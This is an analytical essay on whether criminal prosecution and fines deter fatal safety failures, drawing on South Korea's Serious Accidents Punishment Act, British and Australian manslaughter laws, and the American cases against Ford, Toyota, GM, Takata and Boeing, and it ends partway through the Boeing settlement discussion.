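The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (SAPA), in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text (2021), requires whoever runs a business to set up a safety management system with enough staff and money, prevent accidents from recurring, obey government safety orders and manage the company so that it follows safety law. If a breach of these duties leads to a death, that person faces at least one year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000), or both. The company faces a separate fine of up to 5 billion won unless it supervised the work with due care. Victims can claim up to five times their losses if the breach was intentional or grossly negligent.

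The duties extend to contractors' workers at sites the company controls. A lawyer quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions* said courts had previously punished only site managers, while chief executives in Seoul neglected safety spending.

SAPA also covers deaths caused by defects in the design or manufacture of products, with the same penalties for executives. In principle, a Korean chief executive could go to prison for a fault like GM's ignition switch. But the evidence on how the law has worked comes from workplaces.

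The law took effect in January 2022 for workplaces with at least 50 staff and construction projects worth at least 5 billion won. It began to cover smaller workplaces and projects in January 2024, but workplaces with fewer than five staff remain exempt from its rules on workplace accidents.

### Deaths under the new law

Park, Woo and Lee used this phasing for a difference-in-differences study of national accident statistics from 2017 to 2023, comparing rates of injury, disease and death in companies that SAPA covered with rates in companies it did not yet cover. They found no statistically significant national fall in injuries or deaths, but occupational disease rates fell significantly in construction (p < 0.015).

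The fall in disease may have little to do with the law. Many occupational diseases take years to develop. The result could also be due to chance, because the study looked at three outcomes and more than one industry. With nine independent tests, for example, there would be a 13 percent chance of at least one p-value that low even if SAPA had no effect.

The finding on deaths is also less conclusive than it sounds, because three problems could make SAPA look less effective than it was. South Korea enacted SAPA a year before it took effect, so large companies may have made some improvements during what the study treats as the pre-law period. Smaller companies knew the law would later cover them and may also have prepared early. Even when a large builder is liable for a subcontractor's staff, accident statistics may count those workers under the subcontractor.

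The labour ministry also publishes a count of deaths in accidents it investigates. This count leaves out deaths where the employer appears to have met its safety duties. The table's figures come from *Fewer workers die at industrial sites* (Kim, 2024) and *Deaths from occupational accidents rose by 16 to 605 last year* (Financial News, 2026). The first two columns sort construction sites by project value instead of number of staff.

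| Year | Deaths in workplaces with fewer than 50 staff | Deaths in workplaces with 50 or more | Total | Of which construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 388 | 256 | 644 | 341 |
| 2023 | 354 | 244 | 598 | 303 |
| 2024 | 339 | 250 | 589 | 276 |
| 2025 | 351 | 254 | 605 | 286 |

Some commentators credited SAPA with the drop in deaths in 2023. Choi Tae-ho, a ministry official, replied that the drop came mainly from workplaces the law did not yet cover, where deaths fell by 34, compared with 12 in the larger workplaces it did cover. In construction, deaths rose by 7 on the large projects under SAPA and fell by 45 on smaller ones, but in manufacturing they fell by 15 in workplaces under SAPA and rose by 14 in the rest.

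Choi was right that the 2023 figures are poor evidence for the law, but they are no better as evidence against it. SAPA already applied to large workplaces in both years, so the drop does not compare deaths before and after the law took effect. The numbers are also small enough that, if deaths occur independently, the data are compatible with large workplaces having done anywhere from 17 percent better than small ones to 31 percent worse.

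The ministry also pointed to a slump in construction, where the number of new projects fell by 24 percent in 2023. The slump explains less than this figure suggests, because construction employment fell by only 0.4 percent in 2023 and 2.3 percent in 2024, according to 비즈한국's *A Construction Worker Didn’t Come Home Again Today*, a review of SAPA's first three years. Deaths per construction worker therefore fell by about 17 percent over the two years. Deaths per new project rose, but projects can last for years, so the number of workers is probably the better measure of how many people were at risk.

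SAPA began to cover workplaces with 5 to 49 staff in 2024. In 2025, deaths in these workplaces fell from 187 to 177, while deaths in those with fewer than five staff rose from 152 to 174, which is consistent with deterrence. In the first half of 2026, however, deaths fell by 24 percent in the smallest workplaces, 10 percent in those with 5 to 49 staff and 4 percent in the largest, based on figures in Asia Business Daily's *253 Workers Died in Industrial Accidents in the First Half* (2026). The largest fall was therefore in the group where executives faced the least risk of prosecution under SAPA, although this group does not match the legal exemption exactly, since it includes all construction projects worth less than 500 million won.

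### How often executives go to prison

Executives have little reason to expect prison under SAPA. In August 2025 the research service of South Korea's parliament published a survey of all 1,252 cases so far. Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee* reports that 73 percent were unresolved. Courts had suspended 85.7 percent of prison sentences, compared with 36.5 percent in ordinary criminal cases, and had acquitted 10.7 percent of defendants, more than three times the usual rate. The average fine was 72.8 million won (about $55,000).

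By the end of 2024, courts had ruled in 31 cases and sent somebody to prison in four. Around 750 people had died in the larger workplaces since SAPA took effect, which works out to roughly one prison sentence for every 190 deaths. Some cases were still open, and not every death involved a breach by an executive, but prison would be unlikely even if the rate were much higher. The courts have not become noticeably harsher since. Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026) reported that, of 39 executives and managers whose convictions became final in the first half of 2026, one received an immediate prison sentence and 36 received suspended sentences.

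Executives do not necessarily go to prison after repeated deaths either. Five workers had died at the steelmaker SeAH Besteel's Gunsan plant since SAPA took effect. In November 2026 a court gave a former chief executive of the company two years in prison, suspended for three (김, 2026, *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란*).

Park and colleagues' data end in 2023, when the courts had decided even fewer cases, so their study tests a new threat that the state had barely begun to carry out. It is still some evidence on deterrence, because executives in 2022 could not know how lenient the courts would be. Smith and colleagues found that managers greatly overestimate their chance of arrest. If Korean executives did the same, the threat should have frightened them most when the law was new.

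The heads of large business groups are particularly hard to convict. Two days after SAPA took effect, a quarry owned by Sampyo Industries collapsed. Prosecutors charged the chairman, arguing that he had approved a dangerous method of digging to extract more stone. A court acquitted him in February 2026 because Sampyo had a separate chief executive who controlled its safety staff and budget, and there was too little evidence that the chairman had interfered. Prosecutors appealed. If higher courts agree with that reasoning, an owner can reduce the risk of prison by staying out of safety decisions, which is nearly the opposite of the law's purpose.

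Subordinates can be convicted even when the chief executive is acquitted. 서울신문's *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 ‘중처법’ 무죄* (2026) describes the death of a mechanic crushed while repairing a tow tractor for an air cargo company in Incheon. The court acquitted the chief executive under SAPA but gave the safety manager and a team leader suspended sentences under older laws.

### The Aricell fire

The heaviest sentence under SAPA followed a fire in June 2024 at a lithium battery factory in Hwaseong, near Seoul. The fire killed 23 people, 18 of them foreign nationals, and injured nine. Batteries exploded on the second floor, where workers were inspecting and packing them. Partitions and a temporary wall stood between the exit and the work area where 21 of the victims were found.

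In September 2025 a district court sentenced Park Soon-kwan, the chief executive of the battery maker Aricell, and his son, a senior manager there, to 15 years in prison each. In April 2026 an appeals court reduced the terms to four years for the father and seven for the son, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court cuts battery maker CEO's prison term* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld those sentences in October, along with a fine of 800 million won for the company.

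Jung (2026), in *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners*, attributes the reduction partly to settlements with the victims' families. The appeals court also overturned some charges. It held that safety regulations required an emergency exit in each building, not on each floor, so an exit on the ground floor was enough. It found no legal standard for emergency passageways.

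The case shows how much SAPA depends on the detailed rules beneath it. *한국 산업안전보건체계 개편을 위한 정책보고서* (전, 이 and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between listing the precautions a company must take and setting a goal that the company decides how to reach. A list leaves gaps like the one about exits, while a general goal leaves executives less certain about what counts as a crime. The courts still found that Park had breached SAPA's broader duties, because Aricell's rules for assessing risk took too little account of lithium's tendency to explode. But his son, convicted of professional negligence, received the longer sentence.

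Four years is still far more than most executives have received, and the 15-year sentence may have frightened other executives during the seven months it stood. A company like Aricell would be hard to deter with fines. It lost about 4.2 billion won in 2024 on sales of 2.6 billion, so it might not have paid a larger fine.

### Documents to protect the boss

Soon after SAPA took effect, safety managers complained that they were spending their time on paperwork. A manager quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* said the only thing that had increased on building sites was the paperwork headquarters demanded. Another thought everyone was focused on avoiding responsibility.

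Companies have a good legal reason to produce these documents. In the first 29 convictions, courts most often faulted executives for lacking a procedure to identify hazards (24 cases) or standards for evaluating safety managers (22 cases). A company can write both down without making any machine safer. Prosecutors also have to show that the executive's breach caused the accident, so a file showing that the executive did everything required is valuable even if no worker has read it. Fear of prosecution could also lead companies to conceal accidents, which a later section examines.

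Some of this paperwork is useful, however, because a factory that has to list its hazards may find one it had missed. The ministry reported that the share of workplaces assessing their risks rose from 34 percent in 2019 to 72 percent in 2023, although a government programme to promote such assessments may explain much of the increase. Construction companies have appointed chief safety officers and enlarged their safety departments. 이데일리's *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (2026) reports that companies' safety budgets have grown faster than their research and development spending. If safety spending rose and deaths at large workplaces barely changed, some of the money was probably spent badly, though deaths might otherwise have risen.

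A study described in Asia Business Daily's *Keimyung University Professor Kyunghyun Kim's Team Empirically Analyzes* linked SAPA to lower corporate investment in environmental and social goals. Epstein would see this as a harm from too much deterrence, but it is hard to say whether the lost investment would have done more good than the added spending on safety.

### The 2026 fall and fines tied to profit

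Industrial accidents killed 366 people in South Korea from January to September 2026, 20 percent fewer than the 457 killed in the same months of 2025, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026). Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall this large. A lack of building work is also unlikely to explain it, because the number of construction sites grew in the first half of the year while construction deaths fell by 24 percent.

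The ministry credits closer supervision and President Lee Jae Myung's "war on industrial accidents", which began in 2025. Lee had called repeated deaths at work a kind of intentional murder. Deaths initially rose, by 3 percent in the first nine months of 2025. The Korea Times' *Why do workplace fatalities in Korea keep rising despite gov't crackdown?* (2025) took the increase as a sign that tougher punishment alone was failing.

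SAPA's penalties did not change in 2026, so they cannot by themselves explain why deaths fell then. The Aricell sentence might have made companies fear those penalties more, but the steep fall in deaths at the smallest workplaces suggests a broader cause. More supervision could be that cause, which would fit the evidence from Californian workplaces and American mines. But the government was also threatening companies with new financial penalties during these months, and nobody has yet separated the effects of the two.

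Parliament approved one of those penalties on 1 October 2026. The ministry will be able to impose this civil penalty on an employer whose safety breaches kill three or more workers within a year. The maximum is 5 percent of the company's operating profit or 3 billion won (about $2.3 million), whichever is greater. The penalty takes effect in late April 2027, according to 이 (2026), *1년간 3인 이상 사망 사업장에 영업이익 5% 과징금…내년 4월 시행*.

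The minimum ceiling raises the possible penalty for companies like Aricell. 최 (2026), in *'3명 이상 산재사망 영업익 5% 과징금' 국회 통과, 아리셀·안전공업에 적용하면?*, applied the formula to Aricell and to the owner of a Daejeon factory where a fire killed 14 people in March 2026. Five percent of the Daejeon company's profit of about 16.4 billion won is only 820 million. Under the minimum ceiling, both companies could owe up to 3 billion won if the government's detailed rules allow the full amount. That is nearly four times what Aricell paid after its criminal trial, though Aricell might have been unable to pay it.

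The Federation of Korean Trade Unions welcomed the law but worried that few employers would ever have three deaths in a year. That is surely true of small companies, but the largest builders are more exposed. Asia Business Daily's *113 Workers Die from Industrial Accidents at Top 10 Construction Companies* counts 113 deaths at the ten biggest from 2020 to 2024, an average of 2.3 per company per year. A builder that has already had two deaths in a year would have a strong financial reason to prevent a third, but a company that expects none has much less reason to change, even if it runs a serious risk of a single large fire.

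### Britain's corporate manslaughter law

According to the union research institute 민주노동연구원 (2025), SAPA's drafters borrowed from Britain, including the idea that a company should design its own safety system. Unlike SAPA, Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, in force since April 2008, applies only to organizations. Prosecutors who want to imprison a director for manslaughter have to use the older offence of gross negligence manslaughter.

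The 2007 Act was meant to make large companies easier to convict. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, the case against its operator failed because the "directing mind" test required prosecutors to find one guilty director. The Act removed that requirement. A company is now guilty if a gross breach of its duty of care causes a death and the way its senior management organised the work was a substantial part of that breach.

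British courts convicted only a few dozen organizations in the Act's first fifteen years, and most were small or medium-sized. The first was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, a company with about eight staff, which was convicted after a trench collapsed and killed a young geologist. In 2011 a court fined it £385,000, more than a year's turnover. It remains difficult to prove that the people at the top of a large company were grossly at fault.

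In February 2016, new sentencing guidelines tied fines to a company's turnover. Fines for corporate manslaughter ranged from £180,000 to £20 million. The guidelines also raised fines for ordinary health and safety offences, which are far more common. In cases brought by the national safety regulator, the average fine per conviction rose from about £58,000 to £126,000 in a year.

Neither the 2007 Act nor the 2016 guidelines had a visible effect on workplace deaths. The rate of fatal injuries at work had been falling for decades, and most of the improvement since the early 1980s came before the Act. Deaths dropped around the time it took effect, but the recession also reduced activity in construction and manufacturing then. About 140 workers died each year both in the three years before the guidelines and in the three years after. At that level, a fall of 14 percent or more would probably have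 stood out from chance variation, but a smaller one could easily have gone unnoticed. There was also no unaffected group for comparison.

### Australia's staggered laws

Australia should allow a better test of deterrence, because its states and territories introduced industrial manslaughter laws at different times. The Australian Capital Territory was first, in 2004, followed by Queensland in 2017, the Northern Territory and Victoria in 2020, Western Australia in 2022, and South Australia, New South Wales and Tasmania in 2024. Most of these laws apply to senior managers as well as companies, and in Queensland an individual can receive up to 20 years in prison.

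Early convictions again involved small businesses. In 2020 a Queensland court fined Brisbane Auto Recycling A$3 million after a reversing forklift crushed a worker. Its two directors received suspended sentences for the separate offence of reckless conduct. In 2022, after another forklift death, the owner of a small Queensland repair business became the first person in the state imprisoned for industrial manslaughter. He was sentenced to five years, suspended after 18 months.

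Even with the staggered dates, an effect on deaths would be hard to detect. In a state with 40 deaths a year, a law that prevented 15 percent of them would reduce the total over four years from 160 to 136. A difference of 24 is only about 1.4 times its standard error, before allowing for any random variation in the comparison states. Pooling several states would help, but most adopted their laws too recently to have many years of data afterwards.

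The states without an industrial manslaughter law still had criminal penalties, and most could already imprison someone for up to five years for recklessly exposing a worker to a risk of death. Comparing states would therefore measure the effect of a harsher penalty with a new name, and could reveal little about what would happen if a country had no criminal liability for these deaths.

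## Cars and aircraft: prosecutions, fines and recalls

The workplace laws in South Korea, Britain and Australia punish companies or managers for causing deaths. American prosecutors seldom charge manufacturers with causing deaths, and have mostly accused car and aircraft makers of deceiving regulators or customers about a fault. The table lists the main cases, with a French one for comparison.

| Company | Fault | Deaths | Charge | Result |
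|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Fuel tank that could burst into flames in a rear collision | 3 in the crash that led to the trial | Reckless homicide | Acquittal, 1980 |
| Toyota | Accelerator pedals that stuck or caught on floor mats | 37 to 89, depending on the count | Wire fraud | Deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), 2014; $1.2 billion |
| GM | Ignition switch that could stall the car and disable the airbags | At least 124 | Concealing facts from the regulator; wire fraud | DPA, 2015; $900 million |
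| Takata | Airbag inflators that could explode | More than two dozen in the United States | Wire fraud | Guilty plea, 2017; $1 billion |
| Boeing | Flight software that could force the nose down | 346 | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | DPA, 2021; non-prosecution agreement (NPA) and dismissal, 2025 |
| Airbus and Air France | Airspeed sensors that iced over | 228 | Involuntary manslaughter | Acquittal, 2023; appeal trial, 2025 |

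### The homicide charge against Ford

The Ford Pinto was a compact car with an unprotected fuel tank at the back. In August 1978 a van hit one from behind in Elkhart County, Indiana, and three young women died in the resulting fire. The county prosecutor charged Ford with reckless homicide, which means causing a death by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Steinzor calls the case the first criminal prosecution of a major American corporation over a safety defect.

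The relevant Indiana law had come into force only 41 days before the crash. The judge therefore ruled that Ford could be guilty only of failing to repair the car or warn its owners during those 41 days. Jurors could consider the design as a reason Ford should have acted, but not as the crime itself. Ford had agreed to a recall that June, and its lawyers argued that the company was carrying it out as fast as it could. The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980.

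Ford announced the Pinto recall before the fatal crash that led to the prosecution, so the prosecution could not have caused the recall. By then a magazine had exposed the danger, a civil jury had awarded a burned passenger $125 million in punitive damages (later cut to $3.5 million), and the federal regulator had found the car defective. A conviction would have brought a fine of at most $30,000.

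There is also little sign that Ford's trial frightened other carmakers. *A Responsible Approach to Safety Regulation in the Automobile Industry* (Brookins, 2017) describes GM's 1979 Chevrolet Malibu, which had its fuel tank 11 inches from the rear bumper. GM estimated that lawsuits over fatal fires would cost it $2.40 per car, while a safer design would cost $8.59. In Becker's terms, the safer design would have been worthwhile only if the expected penalty were about 3.6 times as large. GM designed the car before Ford's trial, but according to Brookins it did nothing about the fault until a lawsuit in 1994.

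### Why prosecutors charge the lie

Federal vehicle law does not make it a crime to sell a car with a deadly defect. The Motor Vehicle Safety Act requires carmakers to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and recall the cars, but Steinzor notes that its criminal penalties cover only failures to report. Even that crime is hard to prove because it requires intent to mislead, and Brookins points out that a "safe harbor" can also protect a person who later corrects a false report.

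The duty to report also begins late, once a company has learned of a defect and "decides in good faith" that it affects safety. This gives the company a reason to put off deciding. When a GM engineer reported in 2005 that his knee had knocked the key and switched off a moving Cobalt, the company gave the problem its lowest severity rating, meant for annoyances. GM staff also avoided the word "stall" in a bulletin to dealers. The manager who wrote the bulletin later explained that "stall" was a "hot" word because it suggested a safety problem that might need a recall.

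State homicide laws can in principle apply to deaths caused by product defects. But county prosecutors are busy with ordinary crime, and in the Pinto case Ford's lawyers had far more resources than the prosecution.

Wire fraud, the federal crime of using electronic communications to cheat people out of money or property, is much easier to apply to the facts. It can cover a carmaker that assures buyers a car is safe while hiding a danger it knows about. Prosecutors can often prove what the company knew from its own emails, and they do not have to persuade a jury that an engineering compromise was reckless.

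A carmaker that studies these prosecutions will conclude that it must not lie about a fault it has found. But the prosecutions give it no new reason to fear faults it has not found, and may give it slightly less reason to look for them.

### Toyota: a safer part withheld

In August 2009 a California highway patrolman and three members of his family died when a floor mat trapped the accelerator of their Lexus, a car made by Toyota. Toyota had known since 2007 that the design of some models made this more likely. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation* (2014), Toyota's engineers had responded by requiring a gap of at least 10 millimetres between a fully pressed pedal and the floor. But they applied the rule only to models getting a full redesign, which happened every three to five years, so the Lexus in the crash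 did not meet it.

Toyota was dealing with a second fault, a plastic part that could make the pedal stick. In spring 2009 it quietly had the part changed in new European cars. On 5 October it ordered the same change for American cars as an urgent measure. Sixteen days later it cancelled the order and kept fitting a pedal it knew to be dangerous, because replacing it might have alerted the regulator, NHTSA. Staff passed on the cancellation by word of mouth so that NHTSA would not find a paper trail.

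The threat of punishment had thus made new cars more dangerous, at least for a few months. A weaker threat would not necessarily have been better, since Toyota was protecting its reputation as well as avoiding a recall. But a penalty for having a defect works against safety if a company can escape it by hiding the repair.

After a meeting with NHTSA in 2010, a Toyota employee reportedly exclaimed that "someone will go to jail if lies are repeatedly told". Prosecutors charged no Toyota executives. The company paid $1.2 billion, about 18 times the $66 million in civil penalties that NHTSA had already collected, and accepted a monitor for three years. The Japan Times (2017) reported that a judge dismissed the charge against the company in October 2017.

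When Toyota announced the settlement, it listed improvements to its quality control and said it had added four weeks to the development of new vehicles to help make them safe and reliable. The extra time is one of the few changes in any of these cases that might directly produce safer designs. But Toyota was describing its response to the recalls of 2009 and 2010, so lost sales and bad publicity may have prompted the changes more than the prosecution did. In 2024 Toyota also admitted to improper certification tests on seven models in Japan, including some carried out after the American settlement.

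### GM: a repair for less than a dollar

GM's engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the ignition switch turned too easily. In 2004 and 2005, as reports of stalling arrived, they considered several fixes. The U.S. Department of Justice says GM rejected a change to the head of the key that would have greatly reduced the problem for less than a dollar a car.

At that price, changing the key for the roughly 2.6 million cars that GM later recalled would have cost less than $2.6 million. The forfeiture, the compensation fund and the civil penalty came to about $1.53 billion, so even a 1 in 500 chance of paying them would have justified the change. Nobody in 2005 could have predicted such large sums, but a small fraction of them would have been enough to justify it. Larger fines would therefore probably not have saved these drivers, because the engineers did not think the fault was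 a safety problem.

Once the danger was clear, concealment caused more of the harm. The engineer responsible for the switch had secretly ordered a stronger version, which went into cars from around 2006 under the old part number. Like Toyota in Europe, GM was then building safer cars while leaving the old ones on the road. Because the part number had not changed, colleagues who later compared crash records could not see why newer cars stalled less often.

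A private lawsuit exposed the change. Experts working for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt in 2010, took apart old and new switches and found that they differed. The family's lawyers confronted the engineer with this in 2013. Steinzor credits that confrontation, rather than any of GM's own committees, with forcing the company to act, though GM did not begin the recall until February 2014.

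Meanwhile, a Texas woman had pleaded guilty over a 2004 crash that killed her fiancé, and she spent five years on probation. GM had concluded five months before her plea that the switch was to blame, but told neither her nor the police. In Minnesota, a Toyota driver served two and a half years in prison for a crash that killed three people, until the recalls supported his claim that the car had sped up by itself. When a court attributes a death to the driver, people are less likely to notice a defect, which weakens later penalties.

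GM dismissed 15 employees, five of them lawyers, but prosecutors charged no individuals. They dropped the case against the company in 2018, after the three years of monitoring. GM's later behaviour is consistent with having learned not to conceal faults, but it may not have become quicker to repair them. From 2016 it openly petitioned NHTSA for permission not to recall millions of trucks with Takata airbags, saying the airbags were safe. NHTSA refused in 2020, and GM recalled about 6 million trucks.

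Neither GM nor Toyota has been prosecuted again in the United States for hiding a safety defect, but scandals this large are too rare for that to be much evidence of deterrence.

### Takata: a company that could not pay

Takata, a Japanese supplier, filled its airbag inflators with ammonium nitrate, which can break down after years of heat and humidity. A degraded inflator could explode in even a minor crash and fire metal fragments at the driver. Takata had given carmakers false test results for years. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to wire fraud and agreed to pay a $25 million fine, $125 million to injured people and $850 million to carmakers.

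Takata's fine was small because the company could not afford more. It filed for bankruptcy that June, and a competitor bought most of its business, so we cannot use its later conduct to test specific deterrence. The case illustrates the problem of limited assets, because replacing tens of millions of inflators cost more than everything Takata owned. Only the threat of prison could have added much to the pressure on its managers. Prosecutors charged three former executives, but the executives were in Japan.

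### Did prosecution cause the recalls of 2014?

Carmakers recalled about 64 million vehicles in the United States in 2014, more than in the previous three years combined. The earlier record was 30.8 million, in 2004. If fear of prosecution caused the increase, it would be the best evidence of general deterrence in the car industry.

The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on Toyota/DOJ Criminal Settlement* (2014) calls the Toyota settlement a "complete game changer" that confronted executives with a real threat of jail. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center, an advocacy group for car buyers, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Auto recalls speed up, are on track to break a record* (2014) that carmakers used to look at the cost of a borderline recall and decide against it. He said they were now searching their records for old problems because they feared fines, criminal charges and lawsuits.

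The age of the recalled cars supports part of this account. In May 2014, GM recalled 2.4 million cars, some of them ten years old, because corroded wiring could stop the brake lights from working. It knew of several hundred complaints and 13 crashes but no deaths. Cars that old had not suddenly become worse that year, so GM had probably lowered its threshold for a recall.

It is less clear that Toyota's punishment lowered the threshold for recalls at other companies. By mid-May 2014, carmakers had recalled almost 20 million vehicles, more than 11 million of them made by GM. The rest of the industry had recalled fewer than 9 million in four and a half months, a pace of about 24 million a year, compared with slightly over 20 million for the whole industry in 2013. Most of the early surge came from GM, which was itself under criminal investigation and had started recalling cars with the faulty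 switch a month before Toyota settled.

GM had other reasons to act. Its chief executive testified before Congress four times, and the company faced dozens of lawsuits over deaths and injuries. It was also enlarging its team of safety investigators from about 25 to 60, which would uncover more faults regardless of the law. Carl Tobias, a law professor quoted by the Los Angeles Times, attributed the industry's new caution to liability, the cost of litigation and bad publicity, and did not mention prosecution.

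Takata's airbags then added millions of vehicles to the recall total, and would have done so even if attitudes to recalls had not changed. The larger civil penalties came too late to matter, because Congress did not raise the cap from $35 million to $105 million until 2015.

Prosecution probably contributed to the surge in recalls, but nobody can say how much, because these pressures all reached the industry within a few months. The surge is also better evidence of how companies report defects than of how they design cars, and some of the recalls may have been wasteful. Sergio Marchionne, who ran Fiat Chrysler, predicted "excessive corrective actions", which we would expect from Epstein's argument about over-deterrence.

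### Waiting for another company to go first

Carmakers may also time their recalls to limit the damage to their share prices. *Hiding in the Herd*, a study by Kaitlin Wowak and colleagues, analysed 3,117 car recalls from 1966 to 2013. It used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Under this model, 73 percent of the recalls fell in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without recalls, lasted 34 days and included 7.6 recalls after the first.

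The share price of the first company to announce a recall fell by up to 67 percent more than those of companies that followed, and the fall was larger after a longer period without recalls. Among the companies that followed, those that acted sooner lost less. A carmaker with a fault to announce could therefore save money by waiting for a competitor to announce a recall and then quickly announcing its own.

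Wowak and colleagues conclude that carmakers delay recalls, "whether consciously or unconsciously" (Roddel 2021, *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*). Clusters of recalls alone do not prove this. Several carmakers often buy the same part from one supplier, so finding one defect can lead to several recalls. A well-publicized recall may also prompt drivers of other cars to complain, or engineers at other companies to check their own designs. In those cases the first recall would speed up the rest, which is good for safety.

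The researchers propose requiring carmakers to state when they became aware of a defect, which would help settle the question. The Food and Drug Administration requires this of companies, but NHTSA did not. The rule would cost little and would let anyone measure how long a carmaker waited, whereas a larger fine for late reporting achieves little if nobody knows when the company learned of the defect. The data end just before the Toyota and GM settlements, so repeating the analysis for later years could show whether clustering weakened after the prosecutions.

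### Ford's civil settlement and its record recalls

In November 2024 Ford accepted a consent order for being too slow to recall cars with faulty rear-view cameras and for giving NHTSA incomplete information. NHTSA put the civil penalty at $165 million, its second largest after Takata's. Ford had to pay $65 million at once and spend $45 million on improvements, with the other $55 million deferred. There were no criminal charges.

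The other terms were more demanding than the money. An independent third party would oversee Ford's compliance for at least three years. Ford had to build a laboratory for testing electronics, create a system to trace parts to individual cars, and speed up its recall decisions. It also had to review every recall from the previous three years to check that each had covered all the affected vehicles.

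Ford then set an industry record by issuing 152 recalls in 2025, nearly double GM's previous record of 77 in 2014, according to FOX 9's *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year* (2025). Accardi, in *Ford Sets A Record For Most Recalls Ever Issued*, gives the total as 153, covering nearly 13 million vehicles.

Many of these recalls repeated old ones. The audit found that Ford's software installation system could report a successful update when the installation had failed, so dealers had returned some cars unrepaired. Kelley Blue Book's *Dubious Record* (2025) traced more than a third of Ford's first 103 recalls of the year to the audit, though the share was probably lower by the end of the year. Noble, in *Ford had a record-breaking recall year*, counts about 40 reissued recalls related to software, roughly a quarter of the total. Without them, Ford would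 still have issued about 112 recalls and easily broken the record.

The audit made drivers safer by finding cars that still had dangerous faults, and dealers can now check that an update has worked before they return a car. Nobody would have found the failed repairs by waiting for crashes, because they were only a small percentage of all repairs and owners had no reason to suspect them. This is good evidence that a regulator can improve safety without a prosecution by ordering a company to look for faults.

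However, the audit concerned cars that Ford had already built, so it cannot show whether Ford now designs safer ones. Old faults were still surfacing in June 2026, when Ford recalled over 387,000 vehicles built between 2012 and 2020 for a second time, according to Hughes (2026) in *Ford Can't Even Get Recalls Right*. By July, the year's total had reached 13.5 million vehicles, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Ford Hit 13.5 Million Recalls This Year* (2026), more than in the whole of 2025.

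Other measures of Ford's quality are more encouraging. Noble reports that Ford rose in one year from 22nd to 11th in the reliability rankings of Consumer Reports, a product-testing organization. J.D. Power, which surveys car owners, still rated the Ford brand below average for both new and three-year-old cars, but found that Ford and its luxury brand, Lincoln, had improved more than any other brands in the ratings of three-year-old cars. CarBuzz's *Ford Insists Its Quality Plan Is Working Despite All The Recalls* (2026) quotes Ford as saying its warranty costs fell by $500 million in 2025.

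These measures mostly concern reliability, and a reliable car can still have a rare, lethal fault. Ford had also begun hiring more safety staff before it signed the consent order, although NHTSA was already investigating the company. A better test would compare serious defects in Fords designed after 2024 with those in older Fords at the same age, then compare that change with the change at other carmakers. The answer could take a decade, as it did for GM's ignition switch.

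Recall counts are not a reliable way to compare companies' safety. GM issued only 27 recalls in 2025, but CarBuzz reports that it spent more than Ford on warranty repairs and recalls. A study covering 1985 to 2016, cited by Noble, found that Ford was the least proactive carmaker in issuing recalls, so part of the rise in Ford's recalls may reflect faster reporting.

### Boeing after its first agreement

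Boeing is a more direct test of specific deterrence, because it had a serious safety failure while still bound by a deferred prosecution agreement. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of its new 737 Max airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Prosecutors alleged that two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, about changes to MCAS, so pilots knew too little about it.

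In January 2021 Boeing admitted responsibility and signed an agreement with prosecutors. It agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' beneficiaries, according to FlightGlobal. It had to improve its programme for preventing fraud, but did not have to accept an independent monitor. Prosecutors charged only one employee, a pilot who had dealt with the FAA, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

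On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to end, a panel covering an unused door blew out of a 737 Max 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had failed to reinstall the bolts that hold the panel in place.

That May, the Justice Department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud (*United States v. The Boeing Company*). The timing suggests that the door panel accident made prosecutors look harder at Boeing, although the accident was not itself the breach, since leaving out bolts is not fraud.

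The breach suggests that three years under threat of prosecution did not make Boeing build even the compliance programme it had promised. This is fairly strong evidence against specific deterrence, at least without a monitor. The door panel shows that a company can become more honest with its regulator and still build aircraft badly, and the agreement gave Boeing little additional reason to check its bolts.

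There is some evidence that Boeing became more honest. In April 2024 it told the FAA that workers on another model, the 787, might have recorded inspections they never carried out. But that was three months after the blowout, when the company was under intense scrutiny.

A larger criminal fine might not have changed much. The 20-month grounding of the 737 Max cost Boeing about $20 billion by common estimates, around 80 times the fine. If the prospect of another such loss did not make managers fix the factory, doubling the fine is unlikely to have done so. As with GM's ignition switch, the failure probably happened because the people who could have prevented it did not see it coming or did not gain by preventing it.

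### What happened when Boeing broke its promise

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original charge and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December over the arrangements for the monitor, and set the case for trial. In May 2025 the Justice Department instead signed a non-prosecution agreement and asked the judge to dismiss the charge.

Boeing agreed to pay another fine of $243.6 million, the same amount as the first and about 0.4 percent of its 2024 revenue. It also agreed to pay $444.5 million more to the victims' beneficiaries and spend $455 million on its own compliance. The deal did not require an independent monitor. Government lawyers cited the risk of losing at trial, but O'Connor did not believe them because Boeing had already confessed.

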